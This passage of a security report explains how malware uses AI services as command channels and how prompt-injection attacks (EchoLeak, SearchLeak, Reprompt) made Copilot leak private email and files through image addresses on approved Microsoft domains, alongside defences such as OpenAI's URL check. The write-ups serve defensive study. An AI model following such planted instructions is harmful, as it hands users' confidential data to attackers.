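But false alarms can also cluster on one computer, because an unusual but legitimate program may trigger the same rule every time it runs. That computer then goes to the top of the list too. To tell it apart from an infected one, the team needs to know which program opened the connections, and the network traffic doesn't reliably show that.

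### Evidence from the computer itself

Endpoint telemetry, the records defenders collect from their own computers, does show which program opened a connection. With its account of SesameOp, Microsoft published a hunting query that searches these records for every connection to OpenAI's API and groups the results by program name. For each program, it counts the connections, the days on which they occurred and the computers involved.

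Even if all 200,000 sessions in the invented example went to that API, they might come from only 40 programs. An analyst could review the list in a morning and would recognise most of the names. A program that runs on one computer and contacts OpenAI every day would deserve a closer look. The query works better than a session detector because the analyst judges each program once, however many sessions it opens.

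Endpoint evidence also led the responders to SesameOp. The intruder had made genuine utilities from Visual Studio, Microsoft's set of programming tools, load malicious libraries (files of code that a program uses). The responders searched for other Visual Studio utilities loading unusual libraries, and one of the files they found was part of SesameOp. The hunting query might have listed SesameOp's connections under the genuine utility's name. An analyst would then have had to work out why that utility was contacting OpenAI, which is harder now that so many programming tools have AI features. The program's name is a good place to start, but the files it has loaded may be better evidence.

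Knowing which service a program contacts also helps. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a detector for AI agents that employees install without permission. The paper compares agents with "behavioural twins", the same programs connected to a service unrelated to AI. Two simple rules based only on the structure of programs and connections flagged every twin. The detector, which also identifies the service being contacted, flagged no twins and found every agent in most of its runs.

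Canale and Soulis say the test, which used 12 artificial agents on one workstation, is too small to rank detectors. Its task was also easier than detecting SesameOp, because identifying the service only shows whether a program uses OpenAI, and SesameOp and a developer's legitimate program both do. To tell them apart, an analyst has to look at what else the program does and whether anyone at the company can explain it.

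Some endpoint tools detect less because they scan only periodically. Canale and Soulis's detector scans each computer once an hour, and in their tests a scan caught an intermittently running agent about a third of the time. When a provider shared its hosting network with other companies, the detector could name the provider only during the one to five minutes that the computer kept a record of looking up its address. A product that records connections continuously avoids much of this problem, but it keeps a fuller record of what employees do. The researchers' detector never reads content, and when it finds an agent it shows the user a notice to acknowledge.

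Endpoint records also have to survive until someone investigates. *Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026) describes VOLTA, a program that steals passwords and other personal data, uses commercial AI models to assess what the victim is worth, and then deletes itself. An investigator who examines the computer a week later may find little unless the company copied the records elsewhere at the time.

Unmanaged devices, such as a contractor's laptop or an employee's phone, send the company no endpoint records. The network team can see these devices' connections only while they are on the office network.

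The other big gap is in programs that normally use the web. It is normal for a browser to contact an AI assistant, and Microsoft's query would not list visits to an assistant's public page because it covers OpenAI's API. If malicious software worked through a browser, as it could with the signed-out relay, a list of program names might show only the browser that everyone uses. An analyst would have to find out what had started the browser and whether a person was using it.

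### CLOSEDQUORUM and several providers at once

SesameOp used OpenAI to relay a person's orders. CLOSEDQUORUM, which Talos described in September 2026, takes no orders from a person once it is running. According to *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026), the program puts each decision to a vote among up to four commercial models and carries out the action with the most votes. It is designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency.

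Talos did not confirm that anyone had deployed the program. The public copy contained placeholders instead of working API keys, so the researchers worked out the voting system from the code and never saw a complete run. They linked the program's developer to posts on criminal forums about payment-card fraud, which makes it less likely that the program was a harmless experiment but doesn't show that it works against real victims. Such programs also seem to be fairly rare. TechSpot reports that Fetterman's review of the field found roughly nine named families of malware that used AI, some of them research demonstrations, and that he later found about 20 more samples.

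Domain reputation would help no more here than with SesameOp, because thousands of legitimate applications use the same services. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) quotes Talos's advice to watch behaviour instead of blocking domains. Many legitimate programs contact one of these providers, but far fewer contact several and also access the part of Windows that handles login credentials. A network team could notice the traffic to several providers, but a developer comparing models might also contact all four. Only endpoint telemetry could show the same program trying to access the credentials.

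Defenders can also look for evidence in the program's file. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presents the toolkit that Talos used to find CLOSEDQUORUM. The toolkit searches information about suspicious files for traces such as AI providers' addresses, API keys and the text of prompts. Legitimate AI applications contain many of the same traces, so it also looks for signs of malicious use.

The keys are especially useful because an investigator can report them to the providers. OpenAI alone could disable SesameOp's account, but a working copy of CLOSEDQUORUM could lose access to one provider and still collect votes from the other three. Each provider would see only the questions sent to its own model, so someone with the file would probably have to alert all four.

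## Copilot's sign-in requirement: what an account adds and what it costs

Between 2023 and 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI made their AI assistants easier to use without an account. In May 2023 Microsoft opened the chatbot in its search engine, Bing, to people who hadn't signed in. They got five questions per session, while people with an account got 20. TechRadar's *Microsoft makes it much easier to use ChatGPT-powered Bing* suggests that Microsoft wanted more traffic for Bing and expected some visitors to like the chatbot enough to sign in. In March 2024 Microsoft began letting people make up to ten requests to Copilot in Windows before they had to sign in, according to a company notice copied in *Microsoft Copilot starts to roll out to more Windows 11 and 10* (2024). MacRumors' *You Can Now Use ChatGPT Search Without Signing In* reports that OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to everyone in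 February 2025.

Microsoft reversed course in August 2026. *Microsoft Forcing Copilot Users To Login But Not For Copilot Search Answers* (Search Engine Roundtable, August 31, 2026) quoted Krishna Madhavan, a product manager at Microsoft AI: "Going forward we are requiring all Copilot users to login." The rule did not cover Copilot Search, which shows AI-written answers inside Bing. Michael Schechter, the Microsoft executive who had announced open access to the Bing chatbot in 2023, confirmed the exemption. In November, copilot.com still showed visitors a sign-in page.

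### Microsoft's reasons

Neither manager explained the change. On its support page for that month's Copilot update, Microsoft gives the aim as a "simpler, more cohesive experience" and lists sign-in among the things that may change, but doesn't explain why guests lost access. The update merged the consumer and workplace versions of Copilot into one app. In a notice to administrators, Microsoft (2026) also describes the merger as a simplification and promises that security, compliance and enterprise controls will not change. According to a user's complaint on Microsoft's forum, *Copilot on Edge Android InPrivate Now Requires Sign‑In*, the sign-in window advertised file uploads, voice and a memory that carries over between conversations.

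The sign-in requirement could be an ordinary product decision. The merged app connects to a person's email, calendar and cloud storage, which it can't do unless they sign in. Check Point had called for compulsory authentication six months earlier, after using signed-out sessions as a relay, but Microsoft has not linked the requirement to that call, and the timing alone is weak evidence of a connection.

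The exemption for Copilot Search may not matter much for security. The relay needed an assistant that would open any address a visitor supplied. If Copilot Search only summarises pages that Bing has already indexed, it can't carry stolen data to an intruder's server.

### Who can still browse without an account

ChatGPT still works without an account in most places, with limits described in OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page*. A signed-out visitor can have one conversation at a time, loses it when starting another, and can't save conversations. People in Europe outside the UK have to sign in. None of these limits restricts which web pages a visitor can ask ChatGPT to open, and most look more like reasons to register than protections against abuse. Grok also opened pages for signed-out visitors when Check Point tested it.

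OpenAI trains on signed-out conversations by default. A visitor can opt out, but the setting is tied to the browser and resets when the visitor clears its cookies. Clearing cookies would also remove a usage limit tied to the browser in the same way.

### What defenders gain

Accounts let a provider see which conversations come from the same user, so it could notice if one person asked for the same obscure page ten times in a night. The provider can also set limits per person, so office staff who share an IP address don't have to share one allowance.

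The clearest gain from requiring an account is that the provider can suspend it. An account also helps the provider establish what an intruder did, as in the case of SesameOp, an espionage program that passed messages through OpenAI's developer service. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Hijack OpenAI API in Stealthy New Backdoor Attack* reports that OpenAI disabled the intruder's account and key and confirmed that the intruder had not accessed its other services. A provider can say that with some confidence if it can gather everything one customer did. If an intruder relayed messages through signed-out sessions, the provider could list the conversations that looked suspicious but could hardly be sure that it had found them all.

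Accounts also help the police. In the signed-out relay, the infected computer opens the assistant's page, so the provider records the victim's IP address. If the intruder registered an account from somewhere else, the sign-up record might hold an address closer to the intruder. Copilot accepts Microsoft, Google and Apple accounts, so investigators might have to ask a second company for the person's name, which could be false, but they would still have more to work with than the victim's address.

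For an employer, the main advantage is being able to allow some accounts and refuse others. An accountancy firm, for example, may want its staff to use the workplace Copilot and no consumer assistant. Microsoft has steered companies this way for some time. Its *Changes coming to the Copilot experience for Windows* (2024) describes sending people with work or school accounts to a version with enterprise data protection at no extra cost.

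The firm could once have enforced its policy by allowing the workplace Copilot's web address and blocking the consumer one. Since the merger, personal and work accounts share the address copilot.cloud.microsoft, so blocking it would also cut staff off from the assistant the firm wants them to use. In another notice, Microsoft (2026) advises such companies to use Tenant Restrictions instead, a control that refuses sign-ins with personal Microsoft accounts on the company's networks or devices and leaves the address open. (Anthropic and OpenAI offer similar controls for Claude and ChatGPT.) The firm would then block the public pages of other assistants separately.

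The end of guest access makes this policy much tighter, because a sign-in restriction doesn't affect people who use Copilot without signing in. Some gaps remain. Copilot Search needs no account, so the firm would have to decide about it separately. Microsoft describes the restriction as covering personal Microsoft accounts, so a careful administrator would test whether it also blocks people who sign in through Google or Apple. Employees can also use Copilot on a personal phone over a mobile network.

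The merged app also makes it easier to paste company material into a personal chat by mistake, as Office Watch's *Two Copilot Apps Become One* (2026) warns. Microsoft keeps the data in the two accounts separate, but that doesn't help once someone has typed a client's figures into the wrong one. Tenant Restrictions should prevent this on the firm's own laptops by blocking personal accounts from signing in.

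### What users lose

Some people will leave when they see a sign-in page. Outsiders can't easily tell how many, but Microsoft thought in 2023 that there were enough to be worth attracting, if TechRadar was right about its motive.

The loss of privacy seems more serious, because the records that help the police trace an intruder exist for every other user too. Someone who asks Copilot about a frightening symptom now has to sign in to an account that may also be connected to their email, calendar and files. The question can stay in the account's history, where a stolen password, a court order or a partner with access to the laptop could expose it.

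Signed-out use was never fully anonymous. OpenAI still receives the visitor's IP address, and it recommends that people don't share sensitive information. An account can improve privacy in one respect, since a choice not to contribute to training can outlast the browser's cookies. But a signed-out ChatGPT conversation can be opened only during the current session in the same browser, which may matter more than what OpenAI keeps to someone who mainly worries about another person in the house reading their chats.

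Others can't register, or don't want to. A person using a library computer may have no phone or email account to register with. The user who complained on Microsoft's forum had a smaller problem. They could no longer keep chats separate simply by holding guest conversations in a private browser tab.

Guest access also gave people a fallback when accounts failed. In August 2025 a university systems administrator, mjhelmb (2025), in *Copilot*, reported that the consumer site was rejecting some staff and students because it did not yet support their education accounts. The error message told them to continue as guests or sign in with a personal account. Under the new rule only the personal account would be left, which is probably the option the university would like least. (There was another way in, through Microsoft Teams, for those who knew about it.)

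A provider could avoid much of this by asking for an account only when a visitor wants the assistant to open a particular address live. Most people with a sensitive question need an answer more than a specific page, and a search index would often be enough. Somebody who wanted help with the website of a small local refuge would still need an account. Microsoft's current arrangement is a little like this. Search answers are open to all and the full assistant requires signing in, though the company hasn't presented this as a compromise between security and privacy.

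### When the account is fake, stolen or the victim's own

Basic use of Copilot is still free, so an intruder can register under an invented name at almost no cost. A provider could ask for a phone number, but this would exclude more people, since some don't have one or won't give it.

Requiring an account makes the relay harder to run, even if the account is fake, because the program on the infected computer has to sign in. If every infected computer uses the same account, the provider can cut them all off by closing it. If each computer has its own, the intruder has to create and maintain many accounts. A batch of new accounts that all visit one website is also easier to notice than the same number of signed-out sessions.

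Stolen accounts look more trustworthy because they belong to real customers with a history, and their misuse can be expensive for their owners. Infosecurity Magazine reported that attackers stole an API key from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and used up $600,000 in AI credits.

An intruder may not need to steal an account from somebody else, because NIK C2, the toolkit that Cisco's security group Talos described in October 2026, can use the victim's. It lets its operator steal passwords and record keystrokes on an infected Windows computer, then have one of OpenAI's models analyse the results. The operator types a prompt into a control panel, the program on the victim's computer sends it to OpenAI, and the answer returns through the operator's server. Raghuprasad argues that this takes away time defenders used to have to detect the break-in while criminals sorted through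 the stolen data elsewhere.

If the operator doesn't supply an OpenAI key, the program looks for one that the victim's own software has stored on the machine, which Talos considers a deliberate design choice. OpenAI then bills the victim and logs the requests under the victim's key. According to Mascellino, Talos concluded that this leaves no trace attributable to the attacker. The requests also come from the victim's IP address, so a rule that accepted the key only from the company's own network wouldn't stop them.

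That conclusion seems right about OpenAI's logs, but endpoint telemetry and connections to the operator's server could still reveal the intruder. A spending limit on each key would cap the bill, and a company that gave each program its own key would be more likely to notice when one behaved strangely.

NIK C2 is also more than a laboratory exercise. Talos found three versions and a live server, and judged with moderate confidence that the toolkit is fully functional. But it uses developers' keys and doesn't need OpenAI to carry its orders, so it isn't direct evidence that Copilot's sign-in rule would fail against a relay through the web page. It does show that malware authors have thought of making their victims the customers. A program on a computer whose owner is already signed in to Copilot might be able to do the same with the owner's session. (AI browsers raise a related problem, because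 a website may credit the logged-in user with something the assistant did.)

| Account used | What the provider's records point to | Effect of suspending it |
|---|---|---|
| None | An IP address, probably the victim's | There is nothing to suspend |
| Fake | An invented customer, perhaps with useful sign-up records | Cuts off every infected computer that uses it, with no harm to honest users |
| Stolen from someone else | A real customer who may know nothing about it | Cuts off the intruder and interrupts the customer's work |
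| The victim's own | The victim | Cuts off one infected computer and interrupts the victim's work |

The bottom row of the table looks discouraging, but there the provider at least knows whose account it is and can warn them that something on their computer is using it, which it can't do after a signed-out session (the top row).

### Signed requests from AI agents

An account identifies a user to the provider, but the websites the assistant visits can still identify only the provider, and not reliably. Any visitor can claim to be ChatGPT-User by sending that name, and IP addresses are hard to use as a check because cloud companies rent the same ranges to many customers. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, would let a website verify the sender.

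An assistant's provider can identify its requests with digital signatures, which use a pair of keys. The provider signs each request with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) specifies how this would work on the web. The provider publishes its public keys at a web address it controls. Each request then carries the signature, a description of what it covers and when it expires, and the address where the website can find the keys. The website fetches the keys, checks the signature and keeps the keys for later visits. It can then allow, limit or block that sender without relying on a name anyone can copy.

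The signature must cover the site's name but doesn't have to cover the particular page. Someone who captured a signed request could therefore reuse the signature on other pages of the same site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours and let providers limit the signature to a single page. Cloudflare recommends about a minute, according to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026). If a thief obtains the private key, the provider can only remove the matching public key from its list, and each website may keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until it fetches the list again.

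Companies adopted the system before anyone had standardised it. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025, and a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, took on the draft in September 2026. By then, according to Rijo (2026) in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, Cloudflare was checking signatures across its network and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was signing its requests. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls the feature experimental and tells website owners to keep IP address checks as their default. Meta began signing around 12 October without announcing it. Rijo reports that the bot-detection company DataDome noticed, and found that few requests from Meta's agent, Muse, carried a signature. Because Google and Meta leave some requests unsigned, website owners can infer very little from a missing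 signature for now.

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a particular address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the sender or whether the sender is honest, and that the protocol "does not authenticate human users". Anyone can register a domain, publish a key there and sign requests, then abandon the domain and start again. The system is for senders that want websites to recognise them.

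The provider's signature, like its IP address, doesn't identify the person who made the request. Two signed requests a minute apart could come from two people or from one person asking twice. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* contrasts this with a crawler, which does one repetitive job for the company that runs it. A website can reasonably hold that company responsible for its crawler. When an agent misbehaves, only one customer out of millions may be at fault, but a website that can recognise only the provider has to block all of the provider's customers or none.

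Amazon signs traffic from its hosted browser service with one shared key but plans separate keys for its customers, which would help a website identify a business that misuses the service. Cloudflare wants to go further, complaining in its November 2026 position paper, *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)*, that such intermediaries "strip user visibility". It now offers websites a Hashed User ID, a code that stands for one account behind a shared agent. Rijo (2026) explains in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that this lets a website act against one abusive customer without affecting the agent's other users. Cloudflare has announced a coalition to take its ideas on agent identity to standards bodies, though it hasn't named the members.

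Agents are a real problem for websites, though Cloudflare benefits if websites see them that way, because it sells tools for controlling automated visitors. A code of this kind seems fairer than blocking everyone. If an agent sent every website the same code for a user, the websites could compare their records and track that person across the web without knowing their name. A different code for each website would prevent that. Both kinds of code require an account, so a website that required a code would shut out signed-out users or push providers to require sign-in.

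Signatures could exclude people too. *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026) defends automated access to public information as a central value of an open internet, and points to tools that find, preserve and analyse what is online. Meunier and Major make signing optional and let websites decide how to treat senders. If large websites refused unsigned visitors, a volunteer archivist or a student with a small research program would have to set up keys and hope that the websites trusted them. Cloudflare writes elsewhere that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans," and a signature wouldn't show that a visitor meant well.

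Signed requests would do little to stop the relay through Copilot and Grok, because the intruder owns the website that receives them and has no reason to check a signature or report an abusive user. A code for each user might help afterwards if the agent sent it to every site it visited. Police who seized the server could find the codes in its log and ask the provider whose accounts they belonged to. If the malicious program had been using its victims' own accounts, the police would then know whom to warn.

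## Microsoft 365 Copilot: data leaving through approved domains

An allowlist restricts an assistant to trusted domains, so a hostile email or web page that misleads it should have nowhere to send stolen data. Microsoft used such a list to protect Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace assistant. In 2025 and again in 2026, researchers showed that data could still get out through Microsoft's own approved services.

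Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions inside Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. To answer an employee's question, it searches the emails, files, meetings and chats that the employee can open and gives the model whatever looks relevant. Only signed-in employees can use Copilot, but anyone can send them an email that it may later read. An attacker can exploit this without installing malicious software on the victim's computer.

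### What a content security policy checks

Copilot's answers appear on a web page, and a browser automatically requests each image on a page from its address. If hostile text got Copilot to add an image whose address pointed to an attacker's server and contained a line from a private file, the attacker would receive that line as soon as the answer appeared.

A content security policy can prevent this. A website sends the policy with a page to list the domains from which the page may load images, scripts and other material, and the browser blocks requests to any others. The website's owner writes the policy, so Microsoft, not its customers, is responsible for Copilot's list.

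Under W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), a draft web standard, an entry can name a single file or a whole host. A host entry covers everything on that host, while an entry that begins with an asterisk covers everything on the host's subdomains but not the host itself. W3C recommends the policy as an extra layer of defence, not the first. The browser checks the address it is about to contact but cannot check what the server there will do with the request.

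*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) includes Microsoft's list of approved image sources for Copilot. The list had 29 different entries, 11 of which covered every subdomain of a site. The entries included Bing, Teams and SharePoint, a Microsoft service that companies use for internal websites and shared files.

### EchoLeak

Aim Security, a start-up that sold protection for AI systems, found EchoLeak in January 2025 after spending about three months working out how Copilot operated. The attack began with an email to an employee, containing instructions meant for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email along with internal documents, follow the instructions and put private data into the address of an image. The employee had to use Copilot but didn't have to open the email or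 click on anything. The researchers got Copilot to retrieve the email in response to questions on various topics.

According to Ravia, the attack could expose anything in the model's input, including the conversation so far and any emails or files Copilot had retrieved. A web address can't hold much text, but this offered limited protection because the attacker instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive item.

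Microsoft had expected several safeguards to stop this. A classifier screened incoming text for hostile instructions, but it missed an email that read like an ordinary request to a colleague. A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise every way of writing them. The content security policy would still have blocked a request to the attacker's domain, so the researchers searched the approved domains for one that would pass the request on.

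They first tried SharePoint, where any Microsoft customer, including an attacker, can set up a site, but this worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Then they found a Teams function that fetched any address it received. The employee's browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and a Teams server then contacted the attacker's server. Microsoft's list of approved domains relied on the assumption that a request to a Microsoft domain would end there.

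The employee might have noticed only a broken image. The email also contained an instruction not to cite it as a source, so Copilot's answer didn't show where the instructions had come from. The employer's network team would have seen a browser contacting Teams, which is routine in an office that uses it.

Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 and discovered further problems in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the full fix to May. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, said the process took five months in all, which he considered very long for a flaw of this kind. He told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that it had taken time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that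 customers could have used to prevent the attack in the meantime.

Nobody appears to have used EchoLeak against a real victim. Microsoft said that no customers were affected, and Aim knew of none that were. The entry in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, includes an assessment by the US cyber security agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". Probably only Microsoft could check this properly, because its servers would have sent the requests to an attacker.

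Willison (2025) pointed out that researchers had already found similar leaks in a dozen products. Each product had access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. Aim claims a first in a narrower sense, because earlier demonstrations either needed the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious page or could extract only certain kinds of data.

The most direct remedy would be to keep outsiders' emails away from internal documents. Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications, but Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that Copilot may then ignore relevant information. This would be a serious loss for a sales team, which often wants to ask about a customer's emails. Reddy and Gujral suggest a compromise in which Copilot uses internal sources by default and reads outside material only when the user asks. It could summarise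 a customer's email, but it wouldn't combine the email with internal files unless somebody authorised that. The sales team would still have to do some work by hand, such as checking the customer's complaint against the contract.

### SearchLeak

*SearchLeak*, published by the data security company Varonis in June 2026, describes a second way to get data out of Copilot, this time using its search page. The employee had to click only one link, and it led to a genuine Microsoft address, so checking the domain first wouldn't have helped much. The link carried text that Copilot treated as a request from the employee. Copilot then searched the employee's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image.

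Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished its answer. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. The content security policy allowed the request because it was addressed to Bing. Bing's image search can fetch a picture from a user-supplied address, and this address belonged to the researchers and contained the stolen data.

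The demonstration extracted the subject line of an email, which can contain a login code or news of a planned acquisition. Varonis says the same method could have reached the text of emails, meeting details and any SharePoint or OneDrive file the employee could open.

Microsoft had good reason to approve Bing, since it owns Bing and Copilot may need to show its images. But Bing was already on the list of approved domains that Aim published a year earlier, when Teams was the service that passed the data on. Microsoft closed the route through Teams and evidently left another service on the list that could also pass data on. To find every such service, Microsoft would have had to check every function on every approved domain, and check again whenever a team added a feature, because engineers who work on something like image search have little reason to think about Copilot's security.

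Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) states that Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw and that customers didn't need to act. It was published eleven days before Varonis described the attack, and it lists the flaw as not exploited. It doesn't explain the fix, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft removed Bing from the list, restricted the image search or made its safeguard run earlier.

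Microsoft rated both flaws critical but scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 and SearchLeak 6.5, a gap that makes SearchLeak look much milder than it was. Both flaws received the highest rating for loss of confidentiality. The US National Vulnerability Database scored EchoLeak only 7.5, using the same ratings Microsoft later gave SearchLeak, except that SearchLeak requires the victim to click. The click therefore accounts for one point of the gap. The other 1.8 points come from Microsoft's judgement that EchoLeak also reached beyond the faulty component and let an attacker alter some data.

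McCann (2026), in *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path*, argues that the patch treats a symptom, because models still struggle to tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. That is right about prompt injection, and new flaws keep turning up. Techzine's *Copilot reveals how it got hacked* describes another one-click attack that Varonis found in Copilot, which could expose data from a user's inbox. Microsoft has patched that one too. But a provider can block a particular route for leaking data without fixing the model. If no approved domain forwards requests, an image in an answer can't send data to an attacker's server, even if the attacker has misled the model.

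### What an approved domain will do for other people

The simplest way for a trusted site to send a visitor elsewhere is a redirect, in which the site replies with a different address and the browser goes there. Sites use redirects for good reasons, such as sending people to a page that has moved. OpenAI gives redirects as one reason why lists of trusted sites aren't enough. If a safety check looks only at the first domain, an attacker can sometimes use a link that starts on a trusted site and ends on the attacker's own server.

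In *Connection Allowlists*, a proposal for a stricter browser rule, Google engineer West notes that a content security policy applies to every step in a chain of redirects. Copilot's policy would therefore have blocked a redirect from Bing to an attacker's server. Teams and Bing got past the policy because they fetched the second address themselves, so the browser had no second request to check.

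| What the approved service does | Example | What the browser can check |
|---|---|---|
| Redirects the visitor to another address | A link shortener | Each address in the chain |
| Fetches another address on the visitor's behalf | Teams and Bing in the two Copilot attacks | Only the approved service's address |
| Displays pages that its customers create | SharePoint | The domain, but not whether the customer is honest |

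The last row matters even if no data leaves the approved domain. A stranger's page on a trusted hosting service can contain hostile instructions, and an assistant that trusts the domain may open the page without asking the user.

West's proposal would also cover types of connection that content security policies miss. His draft blocks every redirect, though he concedes that this is unlikely to suit real websites. Report URI, a company that monitors such rules for website owners, says on its product page *Connection Allowlist* that the feature is now in Chrome 152 and by default blocks only redirects to unlisted destinations. The feature closes some gaps, but it wouldn't have stopped either Copilot attack, because Microsoft's servers did the forwarding, outside the browser.

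Varonis advises security teams to treat any approved domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible way for data to leave. This is good advice for whoever writes the list of approved domains, but a company that only uses Copilot can't remove Bing from Microsoft's policy. If the company keeps its own network allowlist, that list probably has to include Teams and Bing too.

### Short lists, long lists and warnings

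Copilot's page needed to load only pictures and icons, mostly from Microsoft's own services, but its list of approved domains still had 29 entries. An assistant that browses the web would need a far longer list. With a short one, it couldn't open a town council's page about road closures, for example. A list long enough for ordinary browsing would include translators, web archives, link shorteners and website builders, many of which fetch, forward or host material for anyone. Someone would have to examine each service before approving it, and the list might still omit the council's page.

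A provider can keep the list of approved domains short and ask the user about every other domain. OpenAI warns that strict rules produce frequent warnings and false alarms, which can train people to click through without thinking. Someone who sees five warnings every working day will have approved more than a thousand harmless links within a year, and will have little reason to check the next one carefully.

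The warnings don't always indicate danger, either. ChatGPT decides whether to ask about a link partly from data collected by OpenAI's crawler. OpenAI says that ChatGPT asks for confirmation of every link to a site whose owner has asked OpenAI not to catalogue it. A safe site can therefore trigger many warnings.

Reddy and Gujral are more hopeful about asking the user. They compare eight defences against the steps of an EchoLeak-style attack, and human review does better than almost any other. But they did no experiments, and they seem to assume that people read what they approve. In SearchLeak, a warning that named the destination would have shown a request to load an image from Bing, and most people would have approved it. They also say a strict content security policy would close the gap that Teams opened, but that is true only if the policy's list of approved domains leaves out every service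 that forwards requests, which Microsoft's list did not.

Copilot could refuse to show outside images, which an employee asking about a contract would hardly miss. Reddy and Gujral also propose loading images through a server that accepts only addresses the provider has signed. An address an attacker built around stolen data would have no valid signature, unless the signing software signed whatever the model wrote. Either option is better for images than a longer list or more warnings, but neither helps when the user wants the assistant to read an unfamiliar page. That is why OpenAI checks the exact address for ChatGPT instead of trusting the whole domain.

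### Reprompt: when the activity continues on the provider's side

In both attacks on the workplace Copilot, the first outgoing request came from the employee's browser, so a browser rule had a chance to block it. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on the consumer version, Copilot Personal, that didn't depend on the victim's browser after the first click.

The victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link containing text that Copilot treated as the victim's own request. Copilot then opened a page on the researchers' server, which replied with further instructions that could depend on Copilot's previous answers. This resembles the relay through Copilot and Grok, except that the victim's computer was not infected and the data came from their Copilot account. According to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026), the researchers obtained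 the victim's name, location and details of events from the chat history. Varonis says an attacker could also have asked which files the victim had opened that day.

Copilot removed private data from the addresses it opened, but this safeguard applied only to the first request. The researchers thought this might have been to keep the service fast. Spreading the stolen data over many requests also got around the limit on how much one address can hold.

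The attack continued after the victim closed the Copilot tab, so the requests must have come from Microsoft's servers, where neither a content security policy in the victim's browser nor an employer's network allowlist could block them. Ars Technica reports that corporate endpoint protection software didn't detect the theft, which is unsurprising because the browser on the victim's computer had only opened and closed a Microsoft page.

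An investigator might still find the link in an email or in the browser's history. An unusually long Copilot link containing instructions would be good evidence of an attack, but it wouldn't show what the attacker took, because the later instructions came from the attacker's server. To find that out, the investigator would need Microsoft to have kept the conversation or a record of the addresses Copilot opened.

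According to BeyondMachines, Varonis reported the Reprompt flaw on 31 August 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 13 January 2026. The flaw did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot. An employee who opened a personal Copilot account on a work laptop was exposed, however, and the employer's tools would probably have missed an attack. Neither Varonis nor Ars Technica reports that criminals used the flaw.

Varonis advises people to close the session and report it if an assistant behaves strangely. Closing the chat wouldn't have stopped Reprompt, though a report might have led Microsoft to investigate. More usefully, Varonis advises providers to apply the same safeguards to every request in a chain, including repeated ones. Microsoft could also make Copilot stop opening pages as soon as the user closes the chat. That would give users a reliable way to interrupt an attack, but it would also stop long research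 tasks that users had left running when they shut their laptops.

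## ChatGPT and Claude: limiting which addresses the assistant may open

Microsoft's list of approved domains failed because a trusted service can pass data on to someone else. OpenAI and Anthropic check the complete web address before ChatGPT or Claude opens it. Their rules differ, but both companies want the assistant to keep browsing the live web without opening an address that someone has constructed to contain a user's private data.

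### OpenAI's rule

OpenAI published its rule on 28 January 2026. In outline, it works like this:

1. A crawler explores the public web and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When ChatGPT is about to open an address by itself, OpenAI's software looks for exactly that address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, ChatGPT opens it without asking.
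4. If it isn't, the software either tells ChatGPT to try a different website or shows the user a warning and waits for a decision.

The check also applies to images that ChatGPT displays.

Suppose a hostile page tells ChatGPT to open an address that ends with the user's date of birth. The crawler could have recorded that address only if it was already on the public web, and whoever put it there would have needed to know the date. Because the crawler has no access to conversations, an address it recorded before the conversation is unlikely to contain the conversation's secrets. People sometimes publish private links by mistake, so a recorded address could still contain a secret, but that secret was exposed before ChatGPT opened the address.

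This works only if the crawler stays separate from the chats. If OpenAI added addresses from conversations to its records, an address containing one user's secret could later pass as public.

The rule seems to have one important exception. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher's account of the technical paper behind the rule, says that ChatGPT also treats an address as safe for the rest of the session if the user typed it. This is sensible because someone who pastes in a link has already decided to contact that site.

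The warning tells the user that OpenAI hasn't verified the link and that the link may include information from the conversation. It also shows the link's address. A user who sees their own email address in it has a good chance of noticing the leak, but a long jumble of characters would be harder to judge.

By March 2026 OpenAI was calling the check Safe Url and also applied it in Atlas, its AI browser, and in Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT reads many sources to write a report. In Deep Research the check covers search queries as well as page visits.

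### Earlier checks and what they missed

OpenAI took nearly three years to get this far. Embrace The Red reported the leak through images to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023, and Microsoft fixed its Bing chatbot that May with a content security policy. OpenAI added its first address check in December 2023, but outsiders couldn't tell how it determined which addresses were safe. The check was also missing from the Mac and iPhone apps for a time.

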